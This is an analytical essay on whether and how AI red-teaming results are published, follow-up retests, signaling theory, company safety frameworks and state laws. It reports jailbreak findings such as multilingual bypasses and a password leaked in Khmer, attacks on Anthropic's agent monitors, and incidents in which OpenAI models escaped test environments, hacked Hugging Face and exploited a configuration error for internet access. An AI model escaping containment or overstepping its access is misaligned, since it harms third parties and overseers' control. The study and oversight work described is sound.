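One tester wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report documented the vulnerabilities and the exploits the team had used. The Decoder reports, for example, that Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups if asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, and that other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Some of the categories in NIST's guidance were reportedly too vague to use. That may have been the most valuable finding, because NIST wrote the guidance for organizations in general, while a flaw in a single product, such as an avatar generator, mainly concerns its customers.

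The Decoder reports that several people familiar with the matter told WIRED the findings stayed unpublished to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so this explanation rests on unnamed sources, though the timing fits. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity and inclusion played a part. But a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too, so the change of president may not be the only reason. In July 2025 the new administration's AI plan called for this kind of red teaming.

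In this case, a government agency with no product of its own to protect apparently withheld bad results. Critics of public tests usually worry that a company will do this. The four companies may still have fixed the weaknesses their representatives saw, but other developers could not check their own models for them, and users of NIST's guidance did not learn which parts had failed.

Kennedy and colleagues presented their paper at CAMLIS in October 2025, a year after the exercise. It describes the exercise's design and mentions "scientifically significant results" without giving any. It also calls the government partner "undisclosed", although Axios had named NIST before the event. The best-known result is still the total of 139, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks the testers tried or how the successes were spread across the four products.

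### NIST's pilot and Singapore's challenge

The online round was part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot. NIST published a report on the pilot in November 2025, just over a year after the testing, so whatever stopped the CAMLIS report did not stop all publication from the same program.

Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Besides the red teaming, NIST ran fixed prompts on the applications and had people use them normally. The harms were so mild because they stood in for more serious ones. According to the instructions for the red teamers (NIST, 2025), television spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and bad meal plans represented problems such as harmful bias. Using stand-ins makes a test less realistic, but it also removes most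 of the security reasons for keeping the transcripts secret.

NIST released its instructions, fixed prompts, questionnaires and some counts. Annotators reviewed 508 conversations, and their calibrated judgments included 49 violations of an application's rules and 218 cases without one. These figures cover ordinary use as well as attacks, so they are not an attack success rate. NIST calls the applications only A, B and C in its example scores, so customers can't tell how a particular product did.

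In its May 2024 plan, NIST promised all the evaluation data to the "participant community", a narrower group than the public. NIST's resources page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists plans, software and a data transfer agreement, but no transcripts. An outsider could therefore try the fixed prompts on another chatbot but could not repeat the red teamers' attacks. The clearest later use of the pilot is NIST's own manual for planning evaluations of the same type, published in September 2026.

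Singapore published its findings much faster. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organized a challenge on cultural bias in 2024, with 54 experts from nine countries taking part in person in November and 308 people online in December. These figures are consistent with the "over 350" participants reported in Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA set out early findings in *Stress-testing AI* in January 2025 and promised a full report in February. It published the report on February 11, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*.

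IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) names the four models tested, which came from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and AI Singapore. It gives the number of replies that testers submitted as biased and the number that trained annotators accepted (1,335 of 2,209 in person and 1,887 of 3,104 online). It also prints conversations in the original languages, with translations and the tester's reason for flagging each one. In one, a tester describes in Thai a rich heir who killed a policeman and escaped arrest, then asks the model to agree that whatever the rich do is always right, and the model agrees.

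IMDA also acknowledged weak evidence. Some testers had forced a model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspected the model might pick whichever group was named first, and suggested reversing the order to check.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) cites the *Evaluation Report* as a bright spot and treats it as showing that safeguards were weaker in regional languages than in English. Regional languages accounted for 69.4 percent of the successful prompts, but IMDA warned that this partly reflected the testers' language skills. The figure also doesn't show how often prompts in each language succeeded. Teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India found it easier to get harmful replies in English, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report*, an account from the Japanese delegation. Because IMDA published its caveats, readers of the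 *Index* can correct the stronger claim.

IMDA's next steps included building benchmarks from the data and automating more of the testing, but not releasing all the conversations. This leaves some disagreements between its account and the Japanese one unresolved. The Japanese account lists a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, while IMDA lists one with 70 billion. IMDA is probably right, since the organizers hid the models' names from the testers. The Japanese account also reports that many delegations found the testing platform buggy, which IMDA does not list as a limitation. With complete logs, readers could check which version was tested and whether the bugs affected the results.

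| | CAMLIS | ARIA pilot | Singapore 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | October 2024 | September to October 2024 | November to December 2024 |
| Red teamers | 30 to 40 | 457 enrolled | 362 |
| Organizers' results | None published | November 2025 | January and February 2025 |
| Most detailed material released | Description of the design | Instructions, fixed prompts, counts and example scores | Counts, method and selected conversations |
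| Later use | None documented | NIST's 2026 planning manual | An international index and a second challenge |

### Levels of release

Organizers can release five levels of detail, and each lets outsiders check something more.

Disclosing that a test took place lets people know whom to ask, but a company can also advertise the test without revealing how badly it went.

**Summary figures** allow rough comparisons if they include the number of attempts, but a single figure can hide differences between types of testing. In NIST's pilot, the meal planner scored 6.30 out of 10 overall, where a higher score means more risk. That score came from NIST's fixed prompts, while the meal planner scored 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in ordinary use. If NIST hadn't published this breakdown, a reader might think attackers had broken the meal planner easily.

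When a report prints examples for each category of failure, readers can judge whether the organizers were right to count them as failures. In January 2026 IMDA ran a second challenge, in which testers tried to extract secrets from simulated applications. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that an application protected its password in English but revealed it in Khmer. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) prints both prompts, and they are not translations of each other. The English prompt asked for hints about a "beloved expression". In the Khmer prompt, the user claimed to be learning the language and asked for the word that solved the level. IMDA acknowledges that the Khmer prompt was arguably subtler. The application did leak the password, but this pair of prompts cannot show how much of the leak was due to the language.

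Full transcripts, such as Anthropic's full set of attacks on Claude 1, let outsiders count the failures themselves, regrade disputed replies and check whether the organizers picked unusually bad examples.

To rerun a test, others need the prompts, the exact version and settings of the system, the grading rule and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because in Singapore's second challenge the same prompt sometimes got the model to reveal the secret and sometimes didn't. Others also need continued access to the system, so if a company has withdrawn the model, the test can't be rerun even with perfect records.

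How much to publish about a test depends on the claim someone wants to make with it. A few good examples might be enough to persuade NIST that one of its categories is too vague. A company that says its new model resists last year's attacks should give outsiders a test they can rerun.

### Reasons to hold back

An attack that still works can help a criminal, so organizers have good reason to delay publishing its exact wording. They can usually publish the type of flaw and the failure rate sooner. For example, NIST could have warned that a model's safeguards were weaker in Gujarati without publishing the prompts about terrorist groups.

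Delaying publication works less well for a model like Llama, because Meta can't fix copies people have already downloaded. The most dangerous prompts may have to stay private for years. In that case, the organizers can let vetted researchers read them under an agreement, as the organizers of the 2023 DEF CON event planned to do with their data. The developer shouldn't do the vetting alone, since it could turn away its critics.

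Publishing transcripts also raises privacy problems. Testers may type in details about themselves or other people, and someone who wrote a racist prompt to test a model may not want it attached to their name. IMDA thanked its in-person testers by name but labeled the speaker in the printed conversations only as "user". Organizers should ask for consent to publish before the test, because tracking down several hundred participants a year later is hard. Organizers will still need to check the transcripts for personal details, which takes time and money.

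A harder objection is that publication may lead to easier tests. If a company expects newspapers to report every failure, it may lend an older model, insist on mild questions or stay away. The 2023 DEF CON event might have had fewer models, or none, without the promises of anonymity and delayed publication.

Organizers can partly address this by agreeing on the terms before anyone knows the results and letting a company publish its reply alongside the findings. They can also report how the testers did against a system with known weaknesses, so that readers can tell an easy test from a hard one. A regulator can also make participation compulsory. Where it is voluntary, organizers will sometimes have to choose between a famous model with secret results and a less famous one with public results. The less famous model is often the better choice for learning about flaws.

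None of these reasons justifies withholding a whole report indefinitely. An official who wants to withhold part of it should be able to point to the passage, name a harm other than political awkwardness, and give a date for reconsidering.

Organizers can also prevent any single body from blocking publication. The agreement can set a date after which the testers may publish on their own, with dangerous details removed, and a university can keep a copy of the report. If an agency stops communicating after an election, the testers can then still publish the findings, though later than planned.

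### Evaluators working inside the company

Some risks depend on systems that the public can't attack, such as the software a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, usually in their offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Regulators already work on site in nuclear power and banking.

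The evaluation organization METR has tried this twice. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

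These pilots were small. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues still think the pilots showed that the approach is feasible and valuable. The discovery of previously unknown flaws at Anthropic supports this view, at least for monitoring systems.

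Publication matters even more here than for a contest, because nobody outside can repeat the test. Charnock and colleagues describe four possible terms of disclosure:

- The public learns nothing about the assessment.
- The public learns only that it happened.
- The evaluators publish a summary.
- The evaluators publish a detailed report.

A company would get the most publicity for the least scrutiny by announcing only that an assessment happened. For example, if it said that respected outsiders had spent a month in its offices but didn't publish what they found, readers couldn't tell whether the outsiders left satisfied or alarmed.

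Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

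This would take away most of the company's power to block publication, provided the contract defines "sensitive" narrowly. Otherwise, the company could argue that almost any weakness in its monitoring is a security secret. It would sometimes be right about a serious flaw, at least until it had fixed it. A neutral third party with the right clearance could settle such disputes, and redactions could expire after an agreed time. The company would still decide who gets access, though, and the evaluators may want to be invited back.

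The proposal also asks the company to publish a report stating which recommendations it will adopt and how, with regular updates on its progress. A senior employee would be responsible for the response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Organizers of public tests could easily copy this. Outsiders can't hold a company to "We take these findings seriously," but they can check whether it keeps a specific commitment such as "We will require approval before the assistant emails a document, starting June 1, and we will not retrain the model this year." They may also want to dispute the decision not to retrain.

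### Returning after three, six and twelve months

Before the test, the organizers should decide who will follow up on it and set aside money for that work. They should assign the job to an office as well as a person, because people change jobs and administrations change.

**After three months**, the organizer should contact every developer and ask:

- Which findings have you reproduced, and which have you rejected, and why?
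- Who is responsible for each repair, and when is it due?
- When will the report come out, and who could still stop it?

Three months after CAMLIS was late January 2025, just after the new administration took office. If the organizers had publicly asked then who still had to approve the report, they might have drawn attention to the problem well before WIRED's story that August.

After six months, the original testers should return, with working accounts and pay, to rerun the successful attacks and try new variations. The organizer should publish the results alongside the developer's account of its repairs. Six months is also a sensible time to review everything the organizer held back. If the organizer depends on the developer for money, a university or another outside group should supervise the retest.

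After twelve months, someone who neither organized the test nor took part in it, such as an academic, a journalist or a legislature's auditor, should follow up. By then the developer has probably released a new model, so the reviewer should ask whether the repairs carried over to it. The reviewer should also ask whether the findings changed a release or a piece of official guidance, who has used the data, and whether the company still cites the test in its marketing, and for which version.

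IMDA's second challenge in Singapore was a new test, though it could be mistaken for a follow-up to the first. It was better measured than the first because it reported successes as a share of all attempts. Attacks that relied on unusual spellings or encodings worked 53 percent of the time in regional languages and 22 percent in English, while appeals to politeness or authority worked more often in English. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gave early observations and promised a full report later in the year. IMDA again kept its word and published the report in June.

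But the second challenge tested for leaked secrets instead of cultural bias, so it cannot show whether Anthropic, Cohere, Meta or AI Singapore reduced the biases that testers found in 2024. Because IMDA named the models and printed some of the prompts, a small group of Thai, Malay and Hindi speakers could start to find out at little expense. They could try those prompts many times on the old and current versions, add new wordings, and send the results to the four developers with a request for comment. If a developer doesn't reply within a month, the group should publish the results anyway, with the questions it asked and the date it sent them.

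## Company promises and when they count as evidence

A developer that receives such results may promise to fix the flaws. A careless company can make that promise as easily as a careful one, so the promise alone is weak evidence of care. Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring, where every applicant claims to be a good worker.

### Spence's model of signaling

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers could tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. He showed that education can separate the two groups even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as good workers find it easier to get.

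In Spence's example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. An amount of education y costs the first worker y and the second y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises anyone's pay by 1, so if y\* is between 1 and 2, it is worthwhile only for the more productive worker. If the requirement is 1.5, for example, only the more productive workers meet it, and employers are right to pay them more. If it is 0.5, everyone meets it, and employers can't use a diploma to tell the two kinds of worker apart.

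To be credible, a signal must therefore leave a dishonest sender worse off for sending it, though it need not be a heavy burden for an honest one.

### Joining a public test as a signal

Suppose a careful and a careless AI company are each deciding whether to join a public test. Joining would give either company a reputational benefit of 5, in whatever units it uses to compare benefits and harms. Published failures would do 1 unit of harm to the careful company and 8 to the careless one.

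| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational gain from joining | 5 | 5 |
| Cost if the organizers publish all failures | 1 | 8 |
| Net result with full publication | 4 | −3 |
| Cost if companies can block publication | 1 | 1 |
| Net result with blocking | 4 | 4 |

Joining a safety test is evidence that a company is careful if all the results will be published, because a careless company would then stay out. It isn't evidence if companies can block publication, since careless ones would join too.

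The signal can become useless even if a company can block publication only some of the time. If the careless company has a probability q of keeping its failures out of the report, its expected cost is 8 − 7q. This falls below 5 when q exceeds 3/7, so the careless company joins if it expects to keep its failures out more than about 43% of the time.

Too much publicity can have the same effect. If a White House announcement raised the gain from 5 to 9, the careless company would join even with full publication, because its net gain would be 1. The published results would still distinguish the companies, even though joining no longer would.

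Blocking also hurts the careful company in the long run. Once readers realize that any company can join safely, they should stop giving credit for joining. Companies then gain nothing by joining, so a cost of 1 is enough to keep even the careful company away.

The example assumes that companies know how careful they are. A company that has barely tested its model may expect few failures and join for that reason. A careful company may stay away because its lawyers are nervous. So a decision to join is weaker evidence in practice than in the example, and readers should give more weight to the results.

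### Costly signals in AI

In 2023, CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied this reasoning to AI. Its central idea is that governments and companies can make their intentions credible through pledges "for which they will pay a price" if they back down, as CSET puts it. The price may be political, reputational or monetary. The report uses the four kinds of cost set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, and each has a counterpart in public testing:

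- Tying one's hands means making a public promise that is costly only if the company breaks it.
- A sunk cost is one the company pays at the start whatever happens later, such as a fee for outside testers.
- With installment costs, the company commits itself to keep paying, for example for a retest of every new model.
- A reducible cost is paid at the start, but the company can recover it by behaving well. A developer could leave a deposit with a university and get it back when its repairs pass a retest.

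AI companies mostly signal their intentions by making promises that would hurt them to break. This is the least burdensome kind of signal for a company that expects to keep its word, but it works only if someone notices a broken promise and penalizes the company.

Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar. CSET's researchers treated this as a costly signal of restraint and compared it favorably with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The comparison caused some friction there, which suggests that companies care how outsiders read these signals.

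CSET acknowledges that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that transparency may conflict with privacy and security. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also raises the questions of how easily a company can fake a sign of good intentions and how the sign's meaning changes once companies have an incentive to send it. Inviting outsiders to attack its models set a company apart when few developers did so. Most leading developers now do this in some form, so the terms of the invitation reveal more than the fact that a company made one.

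### What a strong promise to repair contains

Because nobody can hold a company to "we take these findings seriously," those words cost a careless company nothing. The company behind the email assistant could write this instead:

> By March 31 we will fix the 14 confirmed flaws on the attached list, each of which lets an incoming message make the assistant send a document. Our head of product security is responsible for this. The university's testers will then try the original attacks and 20 new versions of each. If any attack succeeds even once in 100 attempts, we will switch off sending until the assistant passes.

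The list prevents the company from fixing only the easy flaws and announcing that it has finished. The deadline tells everyone when to check the company's progress, and customers know which executive to ask. The testers, rather than the company, decide whether the repair worked. If the company fails, it has to switch off the feature.

Whether a promise is evidence of care depends on the size of the penalty for breaking it. Suppose making the promise earns a company goodwill worth 3, and missing the deadline loses it K. A careful company has a 5 percent chance of missing the deadline, so it expects to lose 0.05K, while a careless one has a 60 percent chance and expects to lose 0.6K. If K is below 5, both make the promise, and if K is above 60, neither does. Between 5 and 60, only the careful company makes it, so the promise distinguishes the two.

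Without an outside retest, the careless company can judge its own repair and may be able to declare success nearly every time. Its chance of an acknowledged failure might then fall to 5 percent, the same as the careful company's, and no penalty K, however harsh, would separate the two.

A careful company sometimes can't promise to fix a problem by a set date because nobody knows how to fix it. It can still promise to restrict the product by that date, for example by preventing the assistant from sending anything outside the company while engineers work on the model.

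### How the companies' frameworks score

Developers make their most detailed public promises in their frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. These frameworks cover dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so they don't address every flaw that a public test might find. But they are the best place to see how companies word a promise to stop or repair something. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the frameworks' usual contents.

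At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Twelve did so, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated all twelve frameworks. Six other companies that made the promise had not published one.

The researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Commitments worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and others checked them for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

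Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos of SaferAI worked on both papers, so SaferAI was partly grading companies against its own proposal. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They describe the standard as aspirational, and the low totals are best read as showing how far companies are from meeting it. The individual scores and quotations are more useful than the totals for judging a promise.

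Four companies shared the highest score, 50 percent, for their promises to stop if their safeguards prove inadequate:

| Company | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It will "halt further development" at its Critical level of capability | Whether it would also withdraw a model already in use |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | It will pause training of more capable models, and for models in use will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | How soon is prompt, and what level is acceptable |
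| Meta | It will stop development if its safeguards fail, for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Whether a rival's model already makes the catastrophe possible |
| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | Whether it will do anything at all |

It seems generous to give xAI's "may" the same score as OpenAI's commitment to halt. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree with some of their scores.

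The frameworks do worse on the other parts of a strong promise. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on whether their safeguards against misuse were sufficient, and both left it optional. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic described such a position in detail. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

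Some companies were much more precise about when they would test. Naver, a South Korean company, promised an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Anthropic got full marks for setting both a time interval and an amount of computing power. Companies are more willing to give dates for tests than for repairs, probably because a scheduled test mainly takes staff time, while a promise to act on a bad result could force them to give up a product launch.

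High scores don't prove good conduct, because the researchers assessed only what companies wrote. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds in July 2025, and the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. A company with good private practices but a thin public document would score too low.

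### A disagreement over one sentence

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have the safeguards the framework requires at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though OpenAI also called the wording "ambiguous".

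OpenAI reads its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. The company may have meant this from the start. But if a company can decide on the day of a release what its own promise means, outsiders have no fixed standard to hold it to.

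Even the clearer parts of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Under the framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. So the people who decide whether the risk is small enough also have to answer for a delayed product.

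### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's promises came under strain in July 2026, when its models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

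The company also published a procedure under which its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

A month later, the monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This pause was much broader than the procedure required. OpenAI said it had investigated the incident and closed the gap, and that it had held back other models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

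OpenAI says it has accepted serious costs for safety. It wrote in August that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and that OpenAI says it won't pass this cost on to customers. In CSET's terms, this is an installment cost, because OpenAI must keep paying it for as long as the monitoring runs.

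California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a very different account. On November 16 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public and misleading people about its safety practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

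According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested these allegations yet. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but outsiders can't check that without a list.

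The two accounts are partly compatible. The state's case is mostly about what OpenAI did before the attack and disclosed afterwards, and a company that neglected its monitoring until July could still take it seriously in September.

The August pause is fairly weak evidence. After a public attack on another company, even a careless developer would have reason to stop for a while, if only to limit its legal risk. The September pause is somewhat stronger evidence because OpenAI's own monitors found the problem, the access was limited, and a careless company might have corrected the configuration and carried on. But Bonta also announced an investigation of OpenAI that month, which gave the company another reason to be cautious.

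The repair has the same weakness as many others: OpenAI reported both the flaw and its correction, and EconoTimes mentions no outsider who retested it. It is therefore a remediation but not a verified fix. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It called full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments about risk, "an aspirational north star". OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into established practice, and the pause ended three days later, so outsiders had no finished standard for judging the decision to restart.

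### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause training if it could not make more capable models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. It made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, before any crisis. In February 2026 it published a third version of the policy without the promise, which it had not yet had to keep.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also argued that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and public goals for safety.

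The earlier version already contained some of this reasoning. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. The unilateral promise was therefore less firm than many people assumed. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. SaferAI's top score of 34 percent was for version 2.2, which Anthropic has since replaced.

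Critics saw the change as a retreat. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cite the February decision. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. By November 24 the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

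The signatures show that many informed people distrust the company, but signing requires little of the signers, and "safe AI company" has no agreed definition. The criticism of the February decision is easier to assess. Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would do little good, but its old promise was informative because pausing alone would have hurt the company so much. Almost any company could promise to pause if everyone else does too, so when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause alone, it removed most of the promise's value as evidence about the company.

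Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly and giving its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Readers of Anthropic's new policy at least know not to count on a unilateral pause. They also know that a company that withdraws such a promise mainly faces criticism, which is a reason to give other companies' promises less weight.

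When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic had recently disclosed a breakout by its own models, similar to OpenAI's, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* mentions. Anthropic's containment may have been better than OpenAI's. To judge that, an outsider would want to know whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses METR's tester found in its monitoring systems in March, and who had retested them.

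### What three state laws add

A law can penalize a company for breaking a promise. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none imposes a general duty to fix the problems that tests find.

| Law | Testing | Publication | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks but can choose their methods | A safety framework, and reports that summarize the risk assessments | Only what a company's own framework promises |
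| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | No standard test that every model must pass | A safety framework | No general duty |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | A safety framework | No general duty, even after a critical audit |

California's law also requires developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's emergency services office, according to the law firm O'Melveny. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. In New York the limit is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reports go to officials, so the public may learn little from them. From 2027, the California office must publish an annual summary, but with the incidents anonymized and combined, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

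SB 53 does the most to make a company's promises credible. A company that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance and protects employees who report violations. This protection matters because employees can often tell whether a company has kept its word long before outsiders can.

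But the fine is small for the companies involved. The RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who take in $1 million in less than a day. Bad publicity and a court's power to demand documents probably worry them more. Stelling and colleagues add that the law is still unclear about what counts as violating a framework, and the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a company can use that uncertainty.

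Fining companies for broken promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, but SaferAI rated the company's older policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep using its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires. Separate documents may be a sensible way to handle different legal definitions, but a company could also put its modest promises in the one regulators enforce and its ambitious promises in the one journalists read. Anyone judging a promise should therefore check which document contains it.

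The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. The Next Web reported that it fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Bonta's lawsuit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The business law allows only $2,500 per violation, but it can apply to misleading safety claims anywhere, including in a blog post about a public test. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices. If the state wins, that order could amount to a duty to repair.

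Illinois comes closest to requiring outside verification. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company fixed a flaw by the date it promised. But if the promise was vague, the auditor cannot clearly determine whether the company kept it. The auditor also has no power to order a fix and can only report that the flaw remains.

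A company that wants people to believe its promise to repair flaws could write the list of flaws, the deadline and the outside retest into the framework it publishes under SB 53. The state could then fine it under existing law for missing the deadline, so a careless company would have good reason not to make that commitment.
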